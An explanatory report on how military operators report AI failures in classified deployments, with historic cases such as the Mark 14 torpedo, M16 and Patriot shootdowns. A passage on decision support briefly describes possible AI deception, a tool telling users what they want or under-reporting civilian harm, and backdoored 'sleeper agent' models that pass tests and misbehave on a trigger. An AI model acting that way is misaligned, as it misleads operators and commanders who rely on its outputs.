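# How operators can report AI failures in classified and other secret deployments

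## Secret AI deployments and who needs to hear about their failures

Armed forces and intelligence agencies run artificial intelligence (AI) on classified networks, which governments keep separate from ordinary ones to protect secrets. Operators are the military personnel, civilians and contractors who use these systems in the field or on a watch floor, and they are often the first to see a system go wrong. Reporting channels exist so that operators can tell someone who can repair the system, restrict it or stop its use. An AI failure here means an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, acts outside its approved limits or performs materially worse than its users were told. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not.

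Most of the public record concerns the United States, especially its Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025. The older name comes from a 1949 statute and the newer one from an executive order, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a dispute between the department and the AI company Anthropic.

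### How the secrecy works

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the American rules for classified information. Officials assign one of three levels according to the harm to national security that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. To see a piece of classified information, a person needs a clearance at the right level, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", which means that their work requires that particular information. For failure reporting, need to know often matters more than clearance level. An analyst and an engineer who both hold Top Secret clearances may still be unable to discuss a faulty output, because the engineer has no need to know about the operation in which it appeared.

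Special access programmes restrict access even further. Only a few very senior officials can create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, they can do so only when the threat to specific information is exceptional and the normal rules for its classification level would not protect it. The number of people admitted must be reasonably small. An agency head can even limit access within the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, to its director and one other employee, or to the director alone. An operator inside such a programme may therefore have very few people to tell about a failure.

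A description of how an AI system fails is an obvious candidate for classification, since officials may classify information about "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems". A database of fault reports may be classified even if each report in it is unclassified, because unclassified items can become classified as a collection if together they reveal something new.

The same order gives some help to anyone who reports a failure carefully. Authors must mark which portions of a document are secret and, where practicable, should put a small secret part in a separate addendum so that the rest can be shared more widely. If there is significant doubt about the classification level, the lower level applies. Nobody may classify information to conceal error or prevent embarrassment, and agencies must let people who hold information challenge its classification without retribution. But challengers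 must exhaust the agency's own procedure before appealing outside it, so a challenge is little use when a failure is urgent. There is a faster route when life is in imminent danger. The agency head or a delegate can then authorise disclosure to people who would not otherwise qualify.

Classified networks also block the crash reports that commercial software automatically sends to its developer. The department's main network for Secret information, SIPRNET, admits only users with a Secret clearance and a need to know, and a separate network carries Top Secret material. Some networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet or to less classified networks, and data moves on or off them only when somebody carries it across. Others connect through a guard, a device that passes only information that meets fixed checks.

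### The AI now in use

The department reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The department's own AI office supplied the number, which indicates how widely the department uses AI but is not a count of systems on classified networks.

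Image detection is the oldest of the large uses. The department's Maven project, begun in 2017, finds and labels objects in imagery and video and points analysts towards unusual activity in near real time. Automatic target recognition is similar. These systems can miss objects or label them wrongly, and an operator can sometimes catch the error by looking at the picture.

Language models, which generate text from written prompts, came later. The department has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude model for national security users, since March 2025, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight other companies to put their AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that in such deals, Impact Level 6 refers to networks that handle secret data, and Impact Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly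 classified systems. Claude had reached classified networks inside a Maven toolkit made by the software company Palantir. This complicates fault reports, because a wrong answer may come from the model, the software around it or the data somebody fed in.

Decision support covers tools that summarise a situation or set out options for a commander. The War Department's press release on the May agreements, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists helping military decision-making among their purposes. Agents carry out tasks through other software without waiting for an instruction at each step. A misleading summary causes harm only if somebody relies on it, whereas an agent may have acted before anyone reads its output.

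AI use is growing fast on the department's unclassified networks. More than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI platform, in the first five months, and they deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Fortune (2026) reported that 1.5 million of the department's roughly 3.5 million personnel were using AI by June 2026. The May release contained no such figure for classified networks.

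### Who can see a failure, and who can change the system

Four parties matter, and none of them has the whole picture.

The operator sees the output and often also what it was supposed to describe, such as the vehicle on the road or the original intercept. Comparing the two provides the most valuable evidence anyone will have. The operator usually cannot see the model's test record or whether another unit had the same fault last week. An operator can double-check a result, work around the tool or, where orders allow, stop using it, but cannot change the tool itself.

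The programme office is the government office that buys a system, manages its contract and approves changes to it. It also holds the test results. For Claude, the department and outside cloud providers test every new model before operational use. They give it realistic prompts and compare its answers with those of earlier baselines and of people. The programme office can demand a correction, narrow the permitted uses or withdraw the system, but it learns how the system performs in the field largely from what units send it.

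The developer, the company or laboratory that built the model or the system around it, understands the technology best but may see almost nothing of its use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's position. The company cannot read the department's prompts. A monitor on Claude Gov records risk scores for those prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. It cannot patch a model either, and has to train a replacement, which goes through testing again. The government did not rebut this evidence, although its case had at first relied on the claim that Anthropic kept a back door, so these facts are about as well established as anything public on the subject. They do not apply to every developer. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only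 arrangement in which the company runs its own safeguards and involves staff with security clearances.

An overseer is a body outside the chain of command that can examine a programme, such as a court, a congressional committee or an inspector general (an official, partly independent of an agency's leaders, who investigates waste, abuse and danger inside it). Overseers can ask questions that a junior operator cannot, and they can publish what they find, but most cannot fix the problems themselves. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on the Military Departments' Security Safeguards Over SIPRNET Access Points* (2019) is a typical case. Auditors checked whether the Army, Navy and Air Force had corrected weaknesses identified in earlier audits. They found that the services had not and made recommendations again, some of which were still unresolved when the report came out.

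Overseers also depend on what the department gives them. Warren (2026), a US senator and a critic of the department's AI policy, complained in a July letter to the Secretary of Defense that the department had given Congress no meaningful details about how it planned to use the new tools or what safeguards it had in place. She asked for the full contracts.

### Why ordinary product feedback breaks down

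A company that sells software to the public learns about faults easily, through data the product sends back, customer complaints, journalists who try to break it, and occasional lawsuits. The company gets very little of this information when the software runs on a classified network.

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude when the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic heard about the problem and worked with its partners and the government to resolve it. The company later told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions, it had "only ever received positive feedback" from its government customers about Claude's performance. The models may have worked well, or operators may have found faults and reports of them never reached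 the company. Anthropic had an obvious reason to stress satisfied customers in a lawsuit, and it cannot check which explanation is right because it cannot see the prompts.

Rare faults are also harder to find in secret deployments because there are few users. When millions of people use the same product, several of them will soon encounter a rare fault and describe it. A tool inside a special access programme may have a few dozen users, all doing similar work, and nobody outside can try to reproduce what they saw. If the same model is also heavily used for unclassified work, that use will expose some of its general weaknesses, but not those that appear only with secret data or tasks.

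The press and the courts do little to expose AI failures in secret deployments. A reporter cannot test the system, and a person harmed by an operation may never learn that AI had a part in it. The Anthropic litigation put useful facts on the record, but it came about because the government had blacklisted a company with the money to fight, and the case was about retaliation and procurement law, not a malfunction.

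That leaves the unit, where the commander who would forward a report is also responsible for the mission that relies on the tool. If the commander reports a fault, the unit may lose a capability in the middle of an operation, or the report may draw attention to a decision the commander based on a bad output. Pressure from above also discourages reporting. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 emphasized speed, and its May announcement, as Warren pointed out, offered no evidence of success except the volume of use, measured in users and prompts, which does not show how often the tool made errors.

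Routine monitoring could reduce the burden on operators, but it is patchy. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that when GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each, three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs. By February 2026, the department's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

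*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill now before the Senate that would require companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more to report to the department. They would have 72 hours to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour. This would help a programme office learn what a developer knows, but operators would still need a separate channel to send their own observations out of the department.

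### Five kinds of report

Suppose an image detector starts labeling ambulances as military trucks after an update, and a crew notices just before acting on one of the labels. This one near miss could lead to several reports, each with a different purpose and reader.

| Report | Purpose | Main recipient | What it might contain here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency report | Get the fault fixed | Programme office, then the developer | Software version, the images, the wrong labels |
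| Safety report | Prevent an accident | Safety staff, usually kept apart from discipline | How close the crew came to acting, and what stopped them |
| Lesson | Let other units avoid the problem | A lessons-learned system, which collects experience and passes it on | Advice to check labels by eye after an update |
| Complaint to an inspector general | Get waste, abuse or danger investigated | The inspector general | Evidence that officials knew of the fault and left the detector running |
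| Protected disclosure | Reveal wrongdoing or danger without lawful punishment | A recipient that the law recognises | Any of the above, if it meets the legal conditions |

Protected disclosure is a legal status that different kinds of report can have. A complaint to an inspector general often has it, but a fault report to a programme office may not, so the operator should check before relying on that protection.

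A good report can accomplish little if it goes through the wrong channel. Filing a lesson doesn't oblige anyone to correct the software, and an inspector general's inquiry may run for months while the detector stays in use. A safety report written to protect the people involved may lack the technical detail engineers need. In a serious case, the crew would want to send at least a deficiency report to get the detector fixed and something quicker to warn other crews.

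Some of these channels barely exist for AI. Defense officials told GAO that they were not prepared to use a common government repository to share what they had learned from buying AI, because department policy did not require them to collect such lessons. Lessons from using AI in the field are harder to gather than lessons from buying it, because more of them are secret.

### Secrecy and hierarchy

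Secrecy is one of two obstacles to every one of these reports, as the 2019 SIPRNET audit illustrates. The DoD Office of Inspector General published a summary warning that the weaknesses could put the lives and safety of personnel at risk, but it classified the full report, with good reason, because the details would help an intruder. A reader without access learns that officials mishandled access forms and training records, "among other findings", but not what the other findings were. AI failure reports raise the same difficulty, because the details that let another unit recognise a fault are often the ones an adversary would most like to have.

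Hierarchy can deter reporting because superiors have power over the person who raises a problem. The clearest recent example involves a company, not an operator. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut it out of contracts for national security systems. In the memorandum behind the decision, the department held it against Anthropic that its leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. The basis for this claim was a remark by one unnamed executive to a software vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the record did not show whether the executive had questioned if the task was proper or if Claude could perform it. In August the court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, chiefly for its public criticism.

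Anthropic could hire lawyers and wait six months for a ruling, but a sergeant or junior analyst with the same doubt depends on a superior for their next evaluation and posting. That superior may also decide whether to pass the report on. If operators are told that the people who could fix the fault have no need to know, they will seldom be able to tell whether that is true.

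## Why reports of faulty weapons were ignored

Armed forces ignored accurate reports of faults in their equipment long before they bought AI. Three American cases, involving a torpedo, a rifle and a piece of intelligence software, are well documented because historians, a congressional subcommittee or a court later examined them. In each case, operators described a real fault, and the officials responsible for the equipment rejected or deflected the complaint for between about one year and nearly nine years. A fourth case, from 2025, involves autonomous boats and drones, and much of the evidence is still not public.

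### The Mark 14 torpedo, 1941 to 1943

The Mark 14 torpedo was the main weapon of American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War. Its exploder, the device that sets off the warhead, had a magnetic part that was supposed to sense a ship overhead and detonate the warhead beneath the keel, where the blast does most damage. It also had a contact part that was supposed to fire if the torpedo struck the hull. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance designed the torpedo, built it at a station in Newport, Rhode Island, tested it and ruled on complaints.

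Torpedo problems began within weeks of Pearl Harbor. On 24 December 1941, the submarine Sargo fired 12 torpedoes at four ships and hit nothing, according to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), an official Navy history. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) counts 45 attacks in the first weeks of the defence of Luzon, in the Philippines, in which submarines fired at least 96 torpedoes and sank three ships. Captains reported that torpedoes were running too deep or hitting the target without exploding, and their complaints went up to the Bureau.

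In late January 1942 the Bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor. Matthews quotes a fleet officer who took part in the inspection. The officer said that during a drill the Bureau's expert turned a gyroscope the wrong way round, apparently to trick the crew, but the officer spotted it. The officer also said the expert found no fault with the crew's preparation or maintenance, then wrote a report that put all the blame on submarine personnel. The officer was hardly neutral, but it is clear that the Bureau repeated its claim that the torpedoes ran at their set depth, and that it did no further tests at that time.

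The Bureau of Ordnance was confident in the torpedo because it had passed its peacetime tests, which could not have revealed the faults. The exploder had only two live tests before the war, both in 1926, according to *A New Perspective*, an article in *The Submarine Review* that largely defends the Bureau. One shot sank an old submarine and the other ran underneath it without exploding. In later trials, crews used an exercise head filled with water so that the torpedo would float at the end of its run and could be recovered. They also set it to pass under the target ship to avoid damage, according to *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, from the Council of American Ambassadors. A camera replaced the magnetic sensor, and the Navy counted a pass beneath the ship as a success. Live torpedoes ran deeper than their setting, partly because real warheads were heavier than exercise heads, according to the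 Naval Undersea Museum. Testing was limited largely because a single torpedo cost about $160,000 in 2017 dollars and the Navy had few to spare.

The deadlock over depth ended because Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who took command of submarines in the south-west Pacific in 1942, believed the captains and could test their claim. In June he had submarines fire torpedoes at fishing nets off the coast of Australia. Submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes before this first net test. One torpedo, set to run at 10 feet, cut a hole at 25, and on average the torpedoes ran 11 feet too deep. The Bureau replied that Lockwood's crews had not balanced the torpedoes properly, so he repeated the test and got the same result. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, confronted the Bureau when he heard about it. On 1 August 1942, nearly eight months after Pearl Harbor, the Newport station conceded that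 it had designed and tested the depth control improperly.

Correcting the depth made the torpedo look worse because it exposed defects in the exploder. While torpedoes ran too deep, few came close enough to a ship to reveal these defects, but now many exploded early. The Earth's magnetic field varies from place to place, and in some waters the exploder reacted to this variation instead of to a ship. On 9 April 1943, the submarine Tunney fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from short range. Cox writes that seven would have hit but exploded too soon, and one carrier suffered light damage.

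Nearly every captain who suspected the magnetic exploder asked for permission to switch it off, and their superiors refused. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had led the exploder's development as a young officer, now commanded submarines in Australia and ordered crews not to disable it. Many captains disobeyed once they were out of sight of land, according to the naval reference site NavWeaps. Some then exaggerated the size of their targets in patrol reports to justify using several torpedoes on each. The ban therefore made the reports misleading, because anyone at headquarters who studied them would have credited the magnetic exploder with sinkings achieved without it.

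Lockwood had by then moved to Pearl Harbor to command the Pacific Fleet's submarines. He had both the captains' reports and decoded Japanese radio messages that described premature explosions. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the fleet's commander, promptly agreed to deactivate the magnetic exploders, and the order went out on 24 June 1943. Christie kept them active in his own area for a while, then gave in and wrote "We are licked" in his diary.

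The contact exploder also failed. In July 1943 the submarine Tinosa hit and stopped a large tanker. Over the next few hours it fired a dozen more torpedoes at the ship, one at a time and from both sides, and none exploded. Its captain, Dan Daspit, kept the last torpedo as evidence. On 31 August Lockwood's command fired three torpedoes at an underwater cliff in Hawaii. The third did not explode, and a diver attached a line to the live warhead so that others could haul it up and take it apart. The impact had crushed the firing mechanism before it could work. Further tests confirmed that a square hit, the kind a skilful crew aimed for, was the most likely to fail. Until new parts arrived that autumn, captains got better results by aiming for a glancing blow. According to Matthews, the whole effort took 21 months.

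### The M16 rifle, 1964 to 1967

The Army created the M16's worst problems after the rifle had already performed well. Its designer, Eugene Stoner, had developed it with one kind of powder, but the powder's maker could not reliably meet the Army's limits on bullet speed and chamber pressure in mass production. In 1964 the Army approved another type, ball powder. Ball powder made the rifle fire faster than its parts could easily withstand and left more residue inside. Stoner later told Congress that an official had asked for his opinion on the change only after the Army had made it.

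Colt, the manufacturer, warned that many rifles would exceed the permitted rate of fire if tested with ball powder. The Army shipped ball powder to troops in Vietnam but let Colt use the older powder for acceptance tests.

Troops also received too few cleaning kits and little instruction, and many had heard that the rifle hardly needed cleaning. Its chamber had no chrome lining and corroded in the damp. In a typical jam, a spent cartridge case stuck in the chamber and the soldier had to knock it out with a rod, if he had one. As complaints grew in 1966, the Army sent a technical team that included Colt staff to Vietnam. The team found filthy rifles and soldiers who did not know how to look after them. These observations were accurate, and they gave the Army a reason to treat the jams as a maintenance problem.

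Soldiers' complaints reached people outside the Army through letters. In the spring of 1967, a Marine who had fought in the hills near Khe Sanh wrote home, blaming the rifle for most of his unit's deaths. He said nearly all the dead lay beside rifles they had taken apart to fix. A New Jersey newspaper printed the letter, and a local congressman, James Howard, brought it to the House of Representatives. A House subcommittee under Richard Ichord took evidence from the Army, Colt and Stoner, and questioned troops in Vietnam.

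The subcommittee reported in October 1967 that the rifle was basically sound and that Army mismanagement had caused most of its troubles. It concluded that the failure of responsible officials to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence". By then the Army had fitted a new buffer to slow the rate of fire and had begun to chrome-plate the chambers. Some of this engineering work started before the letters appeared, so public pressure does not explain all of it. But only the inquiry established that the Army knew about the mismatch between test and combat ammunition while it was telling soldiers to clean their rifles.

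### The DCGS-A software, 2010 to 2019

The Distributed Common Ground System–Army (DCGS-A) was software meant to let intelligence analysts search and combine data from many sensors and databases. It is a closer parallel to AI than a rifle is, because the complaint was that a complicated tool worked poorly, which is harder to demonstrate than that a rifle jams.

In July 2010 Major General Michael Flynn, then the senior American intelligence officer in Afghanistan, sent the Pentagon an urgent request for better analytical software and warned that lives were being lost because of the gaps. Several brigades asked specifically for a commercial product from Palantir, the company whose Maven toolkit later brought Claude onto classified networks. Such requests go up the chain of command to Army headquarters, which was committed to DCGS-A. Headquarters granted some and refused or delayed others.

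The Army's test command surveyed soldiers using Palantir in Afghanistan and reported in April 2012 that 96 percent found it effective. The command also recommended more servers for it. In May it withdrew the report, issued a version without that recommendation and told recipients to destroy the first one. Representative Duncan Hunter, who had taken up the brigades' requests, made the matter public, and the House oversight committee began to investigate. A survey of one product's users is weak evidence that it is better than another, so the testers may have had good reason to revise their conclusion. Telling recipients to destroy the original was much harder to justify, and it made the Army look as if it was hiding the finding.

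The Army did have a case. Its officials argued that Palantir's software did only part of what DCGS-A was supposed to do and did not exchange data easily with other military systems. Palantir also sent its own engineers to help units, so some of the soldiers' enthusiasm may have been for that help rather than the software. But formal tests in 2012 found a new version of DCGS-A unsuitable for operational use and too vulnerable to cyber attack.

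Palantir sued in 2016 after the Army set out to develop a successor to DCGS-A without properly considering commercial products. The Court of Federal Claims ruled that this broke procurement law, and an appeals court agreed in 2018. In March 2019, nearly nine years after Flynn's request, the Army chose Palantir to supply a replacement for part of the system. As in the Anthropic case, a company with money and a commercial interest won on a question of law, and the judges never had to decide whether the brigades had been right about the system.

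### Anduril's boats and drones, 2025

Anduril Industries is an American company that makes autonomous weapons and Lattice, the software that controls many of them. During an exercise in May 2025, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice. The boats rejected their inputs and idled in the water, endangering the other vessels. Personnel worked through the night to tow them ashore and finished at nine the next morning.

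Four sailors put their objections in the routine follow-up report. They complained of "continuous operational security violations, safety violations, and contracting performer misguidances", and named Anduril as the contractor. They warned of "extreme risk to force" and possible deaths unless the software configuration was corrected and vetted immediately. The Wall Street Journal saw the report and quoted it on 27 November 2025, six months after the exercise. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces an excerpt from the article, in which the reporters call such comments unusual for this kind of report. The Navy answered that it had handled the exercise safely, which may be true, but the sailors were warning about future use of the software.

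In a published reply, which Chomsky quotes at length in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril acknowledged that "several" boats had needed a tow because of a software fault, which it said it had fixed before testing resumed. The company argued that large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for such problems to appear. It accused reporters of cherry-picking from thousands of tests a year and of repeating one another's factual errors. As Chomsky reports it, the reply does not address the sailors' other charge, that company representatives had misguided the military.

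Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, published the same week, cites an Air Force summary of tests in Florida that November. One Altius drone dived 8,000 feet into the ground, and a second spiralled down soon afterwards. On the day of the demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million. In January, a Ghost X, a small unmanned helicopter, had crashed near soldiers in Germany. The public learned of that crash from a video on an Instagram account run by an Army veteran. Anduril blamed a rotor and said it had solved the problem. An Army spokesman said the Ghost X had performed strongly overall but needed better power management in extreme cold.

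Only the boats clearly failed because of their autonomy software. The rotor problem was mechanical, and the cause of the Altius crashes is not public. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat*, an entry in an automated incident monitor, lists dozens of articles, but most add little because they repeat the two original investigations. The monitor's machine-written labels class the same crashes as an incident in one place and only as a potential hazard in another.

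It is also not public whether the sailors' report led to the repair. Anduril's engineers could see for themselves that the boats had stopped, and would presumably have looked for the fault anyway. In another case, a formal review seems to have got a quick response. Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system very high risk* (2025) covered an Army memo about a system the two companies were developing. Anduril says that early security reviews found vulnerabilities in the test environment, and that it corrected them within weeks.

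### Four causes that recur

Most of these cases share four causes. Officials assumed user error, the people who had made or chosen the product judged the complaints about it, secrecy prevented comparison, and no test data existed to settle the argument.

Institutions are drawn to blaming user error because it is often the real cause and a training course costs less than a new torpedo exploder. Blaming the user also discredits the person who reported the fault. Several submarine captains lost their commands for supposed incompetence or timidity while the torpedoes were defective, and other captains could see what had happened to them. When an AI system fails, an institution can similarly say that the operator wrote a poor prompt or should have checked the output. Operators will find this hard to rebut if they formally approved what the machine proposed, as Patriot missile crews did in 2003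 before they fired on allied aircraft.

Accepting the captains' reports would have required the Bureau of Ordnance to condemn its own work and Christie to condemn his own invention. The Bureau's pride in its torpedo also led it to dismiss other information. In 1940 naval intelligence passed on a report from a Japanese source about a torpedo with a longer range and a larger warhead than any other known. Cox writes that the Bureau dismissed the report because it did not believe Japan could have built something better than the American design. That torpedo later killed more than 3,100 American sailors. A buyer can have the same conflict of interest as a maker. The Army was defending its own choice of powder with the M16, and its own software programme with DCGS-A. A programme office that chose an AI system and built its schedule around it is in a similar position when an operator reports that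 the system doesn't work.

Companies sometimes question the critic's motives too. Anduril suggested that the press reports showed it was unnerving "proponents of the status quo", and according to the headline of Semafor's *Anduril CEO*, its chief executive accused established contractors of fighting dirty. Rivals may well have helped reporters, but the four sailors wrote their warning in an internal Navy report months before the press had it.

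Secrecy kept the torpedo's faults from people who might have recognised them. The Navy developed the magnetic exploder as a highly classified project on an island with severely restricted access. American destroyers carried a different torpedo with the same exploder, but they fired it less often early in the war, and the Navy solved that torpedo's problems only after submariners had identified the problems with their own. *A New Perspective* argues that secrecy also cut off senior officers, and that Christie would not have known how much research on better exploders was already under way. In the Anduril case, Ukraine's armed forces refused to discuss how the company's drones had performed, citing state secrecy laws. Other buyers therefore had to rely on the company's account, a few anonymous sources, and a British statement that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with its Altius drones.

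Because test data was lacking, neither the Bureau nor a captain who missed could prove whether the torpedoes worked. Poor data also led the Navy to give its torpedo bomber crews bad instructions. It told them to fly low and slow, believing that a gentler drop would protect the weapon. Tests after the battle of Midway, where Japanese forces shot down nearly all of these aircraft, showed that slow, low drops damaged more of the torpedo's parts because it hit the water at a flat angle.

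Reuters could not find out how many Altius test flights had failed. Anduril cited more than 2,000 flight hours but gave no results for them, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. The M16 shows that even good test results may be irrelevant if the test conditions differ from those in the field. The same could happen if an office tests one version of an AI model and deploys another, or tests the model on one kind of data and uses it on another.

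### When the institution is right

Officials who doubt a complaint from the field are often right. Cox judged that some of the captains who lost their commands really had been too cautious. The Mark 14's depth control needed frequent, skilled adjustment, so bad maintenance was a reasonable first guess. Operators also misread what they see. At the battle of the Coral Sea in 1942, American airmen claimed many more torpedo hits than they had made, because they mistook near misses by bombs for torpedo hits. This error made the torpedo look more effective than it was, but operators could just as easily have mistaken an ordinary miss for a defect.

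An institution that withdrew equipment after every complaint would soon run short of equipment. It also has to consider problems that a single unit doesn't see, such as whether a tool that suits one brigade can exchange data with the tools others use. New technology often fails in tests, and a company that fears publicity for each failure may test less. Semafor's commentator thought Anduril was doing very well if the worst charge against it was that its products sometimes failed in testing.

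*A New Perspective* gives the fullest defense of the Bureau of Ordnance. Its author found manuals from 1944 and 1945 that describe much improved exploders, with electric detonators and fewer moving parts, and argues that the Bureau was neither unresponsive nor bumbling. The manuals are good evidence that the Bureau did serious engineering later in the war. They are little help in judging its conduct in 1942, when it had many consistent complaints and did not test them by firing a torpedo at a net.

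The Bureau reasonably suspected the crews, but it treated that suspicion as a finding. User error and a design fault can exist together, as they did with the M16. Soldiers who cleaned their rifles had fewer jams, but the ammunition was still wrong. An investigator who finds a dirty rifle, or a badly written prompt, has found one cause and should keep looking for others.

### What separated the reports that won

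Captains complained about the Mark 14 for months without effect, and a few shots at a net then did more than all of their reports. The number of complaints did not decide the other cases either. The net test worked because it measured one thing, whether the torpedo ran deeper than its setting, and the result did not depend on anyone's aim or courage. The test was also repeatable, and Lockwood repeated it when the Bureau objected. Daspit's record of the attack on the tanker was useful for similar reasons, since the target was stationary, the crew varied the angle, and there was an unused torpedo to examine.

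Independent evidence also helped. Japanese radio operators had no reason to protect American captains, so their messages about early explosions were evidence against the charge that the captains were making excuses. The original image or intercept can likewise provide independent evidence of an AI failure, if the operator has kept it with the output.

Rank mattered. Lockwood had served in submarines since 1914, Defense Media Network notes, and as an admiral could order tests without asking the Bureau. He could also reach King and Nimitz, who had power over the Bureau or the fleet. Rear Admiral Robert English, who held the equivalent command at Pearl Harbor before Lockwood moved there, took the Bureau's side. Whether a captain's report was acted on therefore depended partly on which port he sailed from. Flynn was a general and still could not change the Army's software programme, probably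 because he had no comparable way to settle the argument by experiment.

When nobody inside the military had both the proof and the authority to act on it, complaints succeeded only after they reached outsiders. The Marine's letter had an effect only after it reached a newspaper and a congressman, and the brigades' preference for Palantir prevailed only after a lawsuit. These routes were slow, and going to the press about a classified AI system may be a crime. Operators who cannot lawfully do so have an even greater need for a sponsor who can order a test.

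These cases may give too hopeful a picture, because somebody eventually investigated all of them. Reports that failed completely seldom leave a public record, so nobody knows how many well-documented warnings led to no action. Even an accepted report may not prevent harm. In 1991 the Army accepted a report of a timing fault in the Patriot missile system, but the corrected software reached the battery that needed it one day too late.

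## Recognising an AI failure and recording it

AI failures are seldom as obvious as the failure of the submarine Tinosa's torpedoes, which hit a stationary tanker one after another without exploding. An image detector that mistakes an ambulance for a military truck draws the same box and prints the same kind of label as when it is right. A language model's summary can read smoothly even when it leaves out the most important report. Operators often have to recognise a failure from indirect signs, then record it well enough to persuade people who were not there.

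### Why errors look like normal output

Every detector makes some mistakes, so one wrong label is weak evidence of a fault. A fault may appear as more frequent errors since an update, or as errors that cluster in one kind of light or terrain. A crew that sees a few dozen cases a week cannot easily tell either pattern from chance.

Errors are also hard to notice when the output is plausible. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) describes a tool that combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets with confidence levels. To check a single entry, an analyst would have to redo several steps of the analysis, and often would not have time. The tool could mislead its users with output that looks normal, for example by favouring targets that are easy to confirm over more valuable ones, or by understating the likely harm to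 civilians because the user seems to want a low estimate. Researchers have seen these kinds of behaviour in experiments with advanced models. The memo argues that they could plausibly affect military operations, but documents no case where they have.

Many outputs are never checked against what was there. If a detector mislabels a vehicle and nobody looks again, the error stays in the files as a correct detection. Missed objects are even harder to discover because they produce no alert. A crew that reviews only alerts will learn about false alarms but almost nothing about the objects the system missed.

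Even an operator who catches an error can rarely explain it. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, points out that an AI system's behaviour depends closely on its data, its components and where people use it. A data update or retraining can introduce a fault long after delivery. Sabotage would be harder still to identify. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of "sleeper agents", models that an adversary has altered to pass their tests and misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. The operator would see only an odd error, which is a good reason to record circumstances that seem irrelevant.

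### Automation bias

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, described automation bias as over-reliance on automation. He wrote that it leads operators to monitor a system less closely and to follow its recommendations without thinking.

This bias matters for reporting because an operator who trusts the machine does not see the error and so has nothing to report. A lack of complaints may mean that a tool works well, or that its users have stopped checking it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect the bias to be a particular problem when a system combines several analytical steps into one recommendation and the pace is fast. Operators are also more likely to accept an output that fits what they already believed, and over time they may lose the skill to do the analysis themselves. The memo makes the danger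 credible but gives no measured rates for any of these effects. The experience of the Army's Patriot missile crews is a better source of evidence from combat.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several launchers and a control station. Its computers classify each object in the sky as a friendly aircraft, a hostile aircraft or some type of missile, and show the result as an icon on the operators' screen, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

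The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, in more crowded and confusing airspace, where misidentification was much more likely. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) calls its logic "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who travelled with Patriot missile batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told CBS News that the system showed incoming ballistic missiles that did not exist and marked American aircraft as missiles. Operators wondered whether a target was real or "a figment of a computer's imagination". Other batteries had the same problem.

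In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. A Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's rules allowed it to fire in self-defence, and it destroyed the aircraft and killed both crew members. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that this misidentification was the immediate cause but that several other factors had contributed. One was the failure of the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded signal to show that an aircraft is friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the inquiry suspected a power failure and that the equipment had appeared to the aircrew to be working normally. Neither the aircrew nor the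 battery's crew had an instrument that showed what was wrong.

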